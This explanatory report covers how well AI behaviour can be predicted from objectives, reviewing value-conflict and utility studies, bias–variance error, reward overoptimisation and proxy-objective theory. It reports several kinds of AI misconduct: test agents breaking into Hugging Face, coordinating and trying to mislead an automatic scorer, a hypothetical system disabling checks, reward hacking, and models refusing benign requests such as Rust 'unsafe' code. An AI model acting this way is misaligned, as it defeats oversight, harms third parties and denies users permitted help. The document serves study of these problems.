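A 2026 proposal would apply this idea to AI systems. If a system pursues high scores, developers could promise it a nearly perfect score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they catch it undermining their control. Developers would give up little by doing this if the system pursued scores whether or not they affected the version in use.

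Suppose honest work would earn a system a score of 0.6. The system could score 1 by secretly disabling a check, but there is a 20 percent chance that the developers would catch it and give it zero. Disabling the check is worth 0.8 on average, so a pure reward-seeker does it. Now suppose the developers guarantee 0.95 for acceptable behaviour and add up to 0.05 for quality. Honest work earns 0.98, while disabling the check is still worth 0.8. The system now chooses honest work, although its objective hasn't changed.

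This works only if the system believes the promise and developers have correctly identified what it wants. A system might deny wanting high scores because it expects disapproval. It might also work less hard if the wish for a higher score had kept it trying after its program failed ten times.

Satisfying one objective also gives the others more influence. If a system mostly wants high scores but also wants to help people a little, it might become much more helpful once its scores are safe. If its lesser objective is long-term power, it might start to act mainly on that, though more cautiously because it could lose its guaranteed score. Predictions based on the assumption that the system wants only high scores could then fail, even if they had worked well before and the system's objectives had not changed.

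## What have experiments found when an AI system's objectives conflict?

A system whose objective is a high score behaves like one whose objective is to follow instructions, as long as following instructions earns the high score. To find out which objective has more influence, researchers need cases where a system can't satisfy both. Most experiments use written requests because researchers can produce thousands of them.

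### Requests that force a choice

AI companies write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how their language models should behave. The principles in these documents sometimes conflict. For example, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes might ask a model for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The model can't follow this instruction without misleading the board.

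Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had observed in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and had language models write a request for each pair. They also produced versions in which the user already leaned to one side, which makes it harder for a model to give a bland answer.

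To score the answers, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible replies to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). They then matched each model's answer to this scale and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores. If six models score 5 and six score 1, the standard deviation is about 2. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

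No single ranking of values describes language models in general. Knowing which company made a model helps somewhat in predicting the values it expresses. On the requests that divided the models most, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok more often expressed emotional depth. The company made little difference for other values. For example, some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others, but with no clear pattern by company. These figures count how often Claude 4 Opus judged that a value appeared in an answer, and they don't measure how much of one value a model would give up for another.

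It is harder to tell whether one model's ranking holds from one context to the next. Zhang and colleagues sampled less than 3 percent of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of the 3,307 values, so the same conflict seldom came up in two different settings. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses only 12 pairs, few enough for researchers to repeat each one in many settings. The pairs come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites clash, as power does with concern for everyone's welfare.

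Zhang and colleagues found that refusals varied by topic. OpenAI's models refused requests about chemical risks outright much more often than requests on other topics, and Claude 4 Opus did the same with biological risks. Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude's refusals to a filter that Anthropic uses against dangerous biological content. An observer who used those refusals to judge how much Claude 4 Opus values safety would overestimate its caution on other topics.

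Refusals can also come from a mistaken belief. One user asked for code with "unsafe" types, which are an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. Some larger models refused, while smaller ones identified the request as harmless. The larger models may have put no more weight on safety than the smaller ones did. They may have overestimated the danger, as the baker overestimated how many customers she would lose.

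### Stated priorities and actual answers

A model specification states the priorities a company intends for its models, so it is a natural basis for predicting what they will do. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied, and one of these judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models tested. The judges found at least one of the five answers noncompliant for 24 percent of randomly chosen requests and 82 percent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. They found all five answers noncompliant for 1.1 percent of the random requests and 5.1 percent of the high-disagreement requests.

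Sometimes all five models departed from the specification in the same way. They all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification instructs them to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. It also instructs them to be accurate, and they evidently gave that more weight. A reader could not have predicted from the specification alone which principle they would follow.

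The judges often disagreed too. Any two reached the same verdict only 68 to 77 percent of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent failures are therefore disagreements about what the specification means.

Some evidence suggests that values measured in one kind of test predict behaviour in another. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chiu and others, who wrote dilemmas about dangers such as power-seeking and found that a model's value preferences can predict risky behaviour. This does not mean that one ranking will predict every choice.

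### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for a ranking more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

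Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal curve. If the parrot's mean utility is 1 higher than that of the alternative, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose the parrot half the time.

A utility function can fit an AI model's preferences well only if they are rarely circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate of circular preferences was below 1 percent. Larger models were also more decisive, more consistent across variations of the same comparison, and better described by a utility function.

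This result is stronger evidence than a perfect fit to two or three choices. The function uses 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, and those outcomes allow nearly 125,000 pairwise comparisons. But like Andreoni and Miller's experiment with students, it shows only that the choices are consistent with each other, not that they serve one objective.

Mazeika and colleagues then inferred the models' values from the fitted numbers. They concluded, for example, that some systems put their own existence above human well-being. That inference requires more than consistent answers. As they say, their main method asks for stated preferences, and the outcomes a model chooses don't happen as a result. A model could rank outcomes consistently on a questionnaire but act on quite different considerations when carrying out a task.

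Mazeika and colleagues note that the judgements of people and language models can vary with context and framing, so they presented the options in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model always chooses the parrot when it comes first but only 40 percent of the time when it comes second. The combined figure is 70 percent, and a utility function that fits it will be wrong by 30 percentage points in either order. A model that always answered "A" would choose each option half the time, so it would appear indifferent between them.

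Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options helps researchers measure its preferences apart from the layout of the question, but is less helpful for predicting a single answer. It also corrects only for the effect of order, so if a model responds differently when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a missed gain, the fitted utilities will depend on which description the researchers chose.

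### Consistent and random error

Even if the question stays exactly the same, a model's answer may not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average.

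Suppose a baker who wants only profit asks an AI system for the best price of a loaf, which is 6 dollars, and repeats the question many times. Three systems might answer as follows, with the second and third giving each of their two answers half the time:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 or 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
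| 4 or 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The first system might be giving some weight to the customers, in which case an economist who worked out that weight could predict its answer exactly. No such weight exists for the third system. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of the error *error-incoherence* and define it as the variance divided by the total error.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts per question. They scored the multiple-choice questions with a version of the formula that uses probabilities instead of squared distances, and other versions gave similar results.

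In every setting, the random share was larger on questions that took the models more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each science question by reasoning length, and those at each software repair by number of actions. The longer half had a clearly larger random share, although both halves were about equally successful.

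Model size had no such uniform effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. If a larger model cut squared bias from 1 to 0.25 but variance only from 1 to 0.5, its total error would fall from 2 to 0.75 while the random share would rise from 50 to 67 percent. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a curved surface, and found that bias shrank faster than variance as the networks got larger. The networks seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

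Random error limits any prediction based on a single objective. If someone predicts the same answer m every time, then

average squared error of the prediction = (average answer − m)² + variance.

Adding a neglected objective to the model can improve m and shrink the first term, but it doesn't change the second. For the system that answers 4 or 6, the best fixed prediction is 5, which is always off by a dollar. The observer can do better only by predicting how often each answer will occur. Randomness may also explain some of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, because their measure uses one score per model for each value, and a model might have scored differently on a second try.

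Some of the variance may be predictable to someone who knows what causes it. On the multiple-choice questions, each attempt came with a different set of worked examples, and a researcher who knew how the examples affected the answers could have predicted part of the variation.

Predictions are also more accurate for averages than for single answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias stayed the same. With groups of four, the system that answers 4 or 6 would have a variance of 0.25 and a random share of 20 percent. But averaging usually isn't possible for actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

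Hägele and colleagues inferred that advanced systems are more likely to fail by accident than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Several critics rejected this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that Hägele and colleagues switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. The difference matters in the baker's example, where a system whose goal was to make the bakery fail could recommend 2 dollars on some days and 10 on others. Either price would leave the baker with no profit, but the average is 6, which is exactly right, so the formula would classify all of the system's error as random.

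*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that a hypothesis independent of the models could explain the same results. The measurements still matter for prediction, because an observer who can't tell what the price will be will get it wrong whether the cause is sabotage or confusion. They are much weaker evidence about the systems' objectives.

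Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks that had a known right answer and for which they believe the training rewards had no serious flaw. If the training objective is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve.

### Inferring a motive from a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to obtain a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR and Redwood Research, concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic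 scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had.

Someone who assumed that the agents wanted high scores and understood the scoring would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. That prediction would have failed because the agents misunderstood the scoring, even if they did want high scores. An observer who saw only the break-in might have wrongly inferred that the agents wanted answers, which they didn't need.

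The investigators could examine motives because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 received both labels. It also labeled 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details more broadly and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Agents received nearly four labels on average. When the model had to name one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

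These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. The agents were also unusual. OpenAI had started tens of thousands, but only about 1,200 found a way to communicate, usually because their own task was impossible to solve as intended. Agents with solvable tasks might have had different priorities.

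The attack may have begun, as Levine writes, with a goal that came from another AI agent rather than a human. But only 25 of the 100 agents were labelled as following an assignment or a division of labour, and most of the others seem to have had their own reasons to join.

The transcripts also show how far agents' actions can diverge from their stated values. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but more than 90 percent of the agents active on their message board at the time took part. Yet one agent gave up a plan to email a researcher for access to data after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. If the agent always put the score ahead of its other objectives, it would have given up the plan only if the email seemed to offer no advantage.

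### What the rival models would have predicted

These agents were intensely interested in the scorer, as a pure reward-seeker would be. But some passed on their notes as their own runs were ending, and others agreed to experiments that might ruin their own chances. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to spend effort on anyone else's.

How much an agent stood to lose by helping seems to have affected whether it helped. One agent cancelled an experiment because the benefit looked too small to justify the risk to its own task. Another agreed to end its run early for the others' sake because it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so its own utility might already be near zero. When an agent has little to lose on its dominant objective, even a slight concern for others can decide what it does.

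That concern could be a habit or part of a character that the model learned from human writing. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which fits the idea of a kludge. But one agent worried that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to the others, much as a person might. The differences between companies that Zhang and colleagues found could also have either explanation, because a company's training shapes both its models' character and the habits it rewards.

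The agents showed less sign of being schemers with a long-term plan. They tried hard to mislead the automatic scorer but rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. This is weak evidence against scheming, since a capable schemer might not write such thoughts down, and the investigators say their searches could have missed stronger examples. The benchmark results of Hägele and colleagues don't help much here, because a schemer would usually try to answer test questions correctly.

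Experiments give mixed support to the idea that AI systems develop a single utility function as they become more competent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked outcomes more consistently, but Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors on hard questions did not become more consistent. Both findings can be true, because a system may rank outcomes consistently and still be erratic in achieving the ones it ranks highest.

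A more direct test of the Hugging Face agents would be to repeat the situation and convince them that nobody would check their transcripts. Agents that wanted only their own score should then submit the answers they had and stop, while agents that also cared about the others might first pass on the news. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the model behind about 95 percent of the agents.

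## What happens when the objective given to an AI system leaves something out?

Suppose the kind baker, who values a dollar of her customers' surplus as much as 40 cents of her own profit, buys an AI system to set her prices and tells it to maximise profit. It charges 6 dollars, where she would have charged 5. By her own standards she is slightly worse off, because her profit plus the weighted surplus comes to 19.20 dollars instead of 20.

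The baker's instruction is a *proxy objective*, a measurable objective that an AI system is trained or told to pursue in place of what its designers want. The economist's profit model was a dollar off about the baker's own price because he neglected her concern for her customers. But the baker left her customers out of the system's objective itself, so the system gives them no weight and the profit model predicts its price exactly. Someone who predicted the system's price from what the baker wants would be a dollar off.

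The two mistakes also need different fixes. The economist should add the customers to his model of the baker, but adding them to a model of the pricing system would make that model less accurate. The baker has to change the system itself. The proxy predicts the system's behaviour only if the system pursues it, and the system may have learned a different goal that fits the same training.

### A small weight and a large loss

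The baker loses 80 cents by leaving her customers out of the objective. If she cared half as much about them, she would lose only about 18 cents, roughly as the formula for small weights predicts. But that formula assumes that the objective the system maximises has a smooth peak, as profit does at 6 dollars. Many proxies have no such peak, and the system increases them as far as it can.

Imagine that a designer has 10 units of some resource to divide between two goods, a and b, and gives an AI system a proxy that counts only a. The system moves everything it can into a. The harm depends on what happens to the true value as b runs out:

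| True value | Best split (a, b) | Value at the best split | Value as b approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a + 0.2√b | 9.62, 0.38 | 3.22 | 3.16 |
| log a + 0.2 log b | 8.33, 1.67 | 2.22 | Falls without limit |

With square roots, ignoring b lowers the value of the full objective by 1.9 percent. With logarithms, every tenfold cut in b lowers it by another 0.46, while moving all of b into a raises the first term by at most 0.18. The weight on b is 0.2 in both cases, so a small weight guarantees a small loss only if the outcome without b is tolerable.

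A small mistake in the objective can also do a lot of harm when the system can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for a step towards a goal as well as rewarding the goal itself. Suppose a catering order brings in 100 dollars but occupies the bakery's kitchen for 100 hours, so filling orders earns a dollar an hour. If the designer adds a bonus of 5 dollars for every hour the kitchen stands ready, the system will keep it ready forever and never fill an order.

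### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when omitting something from an AI system's objective must eventually do harm. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources mean that they can't all increase without limit. The system is given a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising that proxy as far as it can.

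If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. This happens to b in both examples, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may not be a bad outcome.

Their main theorem shows when leaving something out is harmful. For any level of true value, however low, the system will eventually push the true value to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the proxy covers. This holds exactly when, for every level of value, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least that much is *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.

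The logarithmic example satisfies the theorem if one measures each good by its logarithm, since log b can fall without limit. The square-root example does not satisfy it, because b cannot go below zero, where the value is still 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for the set to be compact. The value gained per unit of resource must never increase as an attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Total value and total resource use must each be the sum of separate contributions from the attributes. Each additional unit of an attribute must also require at least some fixed amount of resources.

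"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the problem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. If the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, the value at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement until each is at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, assuming they can't go lower. The value is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

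### Which assumptions are doubtful?

The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources, but sometimes increasing an omitted attribute also increases the proxy. When customers who came in for bread also bought cakes, even a baker who wanted only profit charged 5 dollars. A pricing system designed to maximise profit would also charge 5 dollars, so her customers would get cheaper bread even though the system's objective left out their interests.

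For the omission to do harm, the system must also optimize the proxy far enough. In the logarithmic example, if the system starts from an even split, moving resources from b to a first raises the true value from 1.93 to 2.22. The value then declines, but it doesn't fall below its starting point until b is under 0.17, so a system that stops before then still improves on the starting split.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, conclude from a related model that competence can be more dangerous than incompetence. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes could do far more damage, unless the designers gave it more information about what they want than is practical. Limiting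 its abilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce something useful. The argument depends on the premise that maximising an arbitrary objective would almost always leave the world far worse than it is now.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that nobody ever changes the proxy. At the even split, another unit of a is worth about 0.2 and another unit of b about 0.04, so a proxy that counts only a is a good guide at first. An additional unit of either becomes equally valuable when a reaches 8.33, and a designer who stops the system there loses nothing by leaving b out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to the proxy can guarantee improvement, provided that the system doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People also have to notice that b is running out, and the system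 has to let them intervene.

A second remedy is for the system to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the designer may not know all the omitted attributes, which makes it hard to tell the system to leave them alone.

A proxy can also include everything people value but get the trade-offs wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objected that the theorem ignores such proxies. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up his objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and found that these proxies can be disastrous too. If the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, then for every outcome in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases, some proxy that values all the attributes will lead the system there.

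In the logarithmic example, suppose the proxy is log a + 0.0001 log b. The proxy includes both goods, but the system leaves only 0.001 units of b, and the true value is 0.92 instead of 2.22. Similarly, if the objective of a system that runs a restaurant includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives satisfaction very little weight, the system could serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

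In another of their models, Cross and colleagues require the proxy to agree closely with people's values in nearly all situations. However strict this requirement is, some proxy that meets it still scores the worst possible situation highest, because its score can rise sharply in a narrow region around that situation and agree with people's values everywhere else. They acknowledge that such a proxy isn't very natural. They prove that dangerous proxies exist, but don't estimate how often training would produce one.

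### Too much optimisation

Experiments can show how quickly a proxy goes wrong. Developers often train AI assistants with a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's comparisons of replies and then scores new ones. The score is a proxy for what people would think of a reply. To study what happens as an assistant gets better at getting high scores, researchers need many human judgements, which are expensive.

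Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements of pairs of replies, then optimised replies for the proxies' scores in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model wrote n replies and they kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write higher-scoring replies.

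They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is a measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true score changes by about

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α reflects how much optimising the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly that benefit shrinks as optimisation continues. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks when d is α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone when d is α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at a d of 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 replies. The whole gain is gone at a d of 4, which means choosing the best of about 24 million. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not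 see the true score peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Making the language model larger didn't make the peak come earlier. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original replies had much the same effect as stopping the training early, but Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on the training settings.

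These experiments used GPT-3-generation models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

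Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with newer open models. The model that stood in for people had 70 billion adjustable numbers, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true score that best-of-n could reach. In their theory, the possible gain grows no faster than

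√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence. The experiments fitted √log M well, though log M alone did nearly as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40 percent. Collecting more data therefore lets a developer optimise harder, but only slightly. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train the language model, and they have yet to test the result on human preferences.

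According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining the reward model with fresh human feedback slows the divergence between proxy and true reward, but each round helps less than the one before.

The decline can start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the number of correct answers to 84 test questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the full training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

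Imperfect proxies can follow different curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every reply correctly, so choosing the reply with the highest score does no harm. Depending on the error, the true score may also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Even an error that preserves the ranking of behaviours can slow training, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026).

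### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a proxy is safe to maximise depends partly on how its errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues work out a mild case, in which the proxy is the true quality plus an unrelated error and both follow a normal curve. A reply's expected true advantage over the average is then

its advantage on the proxy × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

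If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better than average, and one that scores 10 points above is about 5 points better. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still predicts a better reply. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so their proxies must have had a more harmful kind of error.

Now suppose that ordinary replies never score above 10, but one reply in a thousand triggers a fault in the scorer and gets 100 points whatever its quality. In best-of-10, such a reply wins only about 1 percent of the time, so the proxy still works very well. In best-of-10,000, one almost always wins, and the result is no better than a reply chosen at random.

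An error distribution has a *heavy tail* if errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied training with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. If the errors have a light tail, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit. If the tail is heavy, some ways of behaving earn an enormous reward but are no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found that the models' errors were consistent with a light tail, though they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

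A light tail is less reassuring if the error depends on quality. The legal model's answers gained citations and length as they lost accuracy, so its proxy's errors probably depended on how good the answers were. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent and finds that the effect of the tail can then reverse, so that among heavy-tailed errors, those with somewhat lighter tails make the true value fall faster.

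### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Earlier researchers found that the only proxy that can be optimised to any degree without risking a lower true reward is a rescaled copy of the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore set a weaker requirement. They start from some existing behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that this behaviour produces. They say *reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the existing behaviour earns.

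In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is to shorten everyone's journey, but the cars are trained to maximise a proxy, average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, which let the traffic already on the motorway move faster while other drivers waited indefinitely.

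Human drivers hardly ever do this, which suggests a remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are measured from the existing behaviour, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the system's division of time among situations and actions differs from that of the existing behaviour. If the system keeps to half of the usual situations and actions, in the same relative proportions as before, χ² is 1, and if it keeps to a fifth of them, χ² is 4.

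With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 in the first case. In the second case, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. The result also holds only if the system does nothing that the existing behaviour never does.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained systems to maximise the proxy minus a penalty based on this divergence. Higher numbers are better:

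| Task | Existing behaviour | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

Without the penalty, every system did worse than the behaviour it was supposed to improve on. With the penalty, the traffic and insulin systems achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, while the pandemic system achieved only 11 percent. The pandemic system's proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. The penalty limits the harm from such an omission by keeping the system close to existing behaviour, but it doesn't supply the missing objective.

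For the chatbot, a larger reward model again stood in for people. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on its scores directly because they found that strong optimisation could exploit them too. The results for all four tasks make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they use the penalty strength that led to the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way. Based on the theory, the designer could make it proportional to √(1 − r²) and estimate r by having people judge a sample of ordinary behaviour.

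## How far can a prediction be carried into a new situation?

Suppose the baker cares about her neighbours but not about strangers, and she spends 300 days selling bread to strangers at the railway kiosk. The profit model correctly predicts her price of 6 dollars every day. Back in the village, she will charge 5 dollars if she values a dollar of her neighbours' surplus at 40 cents of her own profit, and 2 dollars if she values it as highly as her own dollar. Both weights fit all 300 days at the kiosk, and so does a weight of zero. The model's record there is therefore no evidence that she cares little about her neighbours, and another 300 days with strangers wouldn't provide any.

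To predict an agent in an unfamiliar situation, an observer needs to know what it wants, what it expects each action to lead to, and how well it chooses. Past behaviour can leave any of these uncertain.

### When the objective is known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) start with a favourable case. The observer knows an AI system's utility function, and the system always takes the action it believes has the highest expected utility. The system is also *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about what each action leads to in its training environment. The observer has unlimited data from that environment but can't see the system's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what.

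Someone then changes the environment. The observer can rule out an action if some other action is better in every world model that fits the data. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the dangerous action is the one ruled out.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. It has two levels, and neither treatment changes it. For every 100 patients, the training data look like this:

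| Blood pressure | Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Level 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table doesn't show which treatment is better for them, even though B did better at that level and no worse at the other. The 40 patients who were already at level 1 may differ from the other 60 in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness, and nobody has seen how either treatment works on those 60 once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit the table exactly. In one, B would cure 80 of the 100 patients and A only 20. In the other, A would cure 80 and B only 40. The system will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second.

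Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action. In a simple case like this, the observer can rule out A only if B's lead among the patients the drug doesn't affect is larger than the number of patients it does affect. B leads by 20 among the 40 patients already at level 1, but the drug affects the other 60, so B could cure anywhere from 40 fewer patients than A to 80 more. If 80 patients had started at level 1, and B had cured all of them and A only 40, then B's lead of 40 would have exceeded the 20 patients the drug affected. When the condition fails, there are always two world models that fit the data and lead to opposite choices, so no further analysis of the same data can settle the question.

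The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the worst cases, per 100 patients, after relaxing some of them:

| What the observer assumes | B could be worse than A by | A could be worse than B by |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, correct beliefs about training | 40 | 80 |
| Known utility, slightly wrong beliefs about training | 55 | 88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recorded recoveries | 64 | 82 |
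| The system pursues a proxy with no known link to recovery | 100 | 100 |

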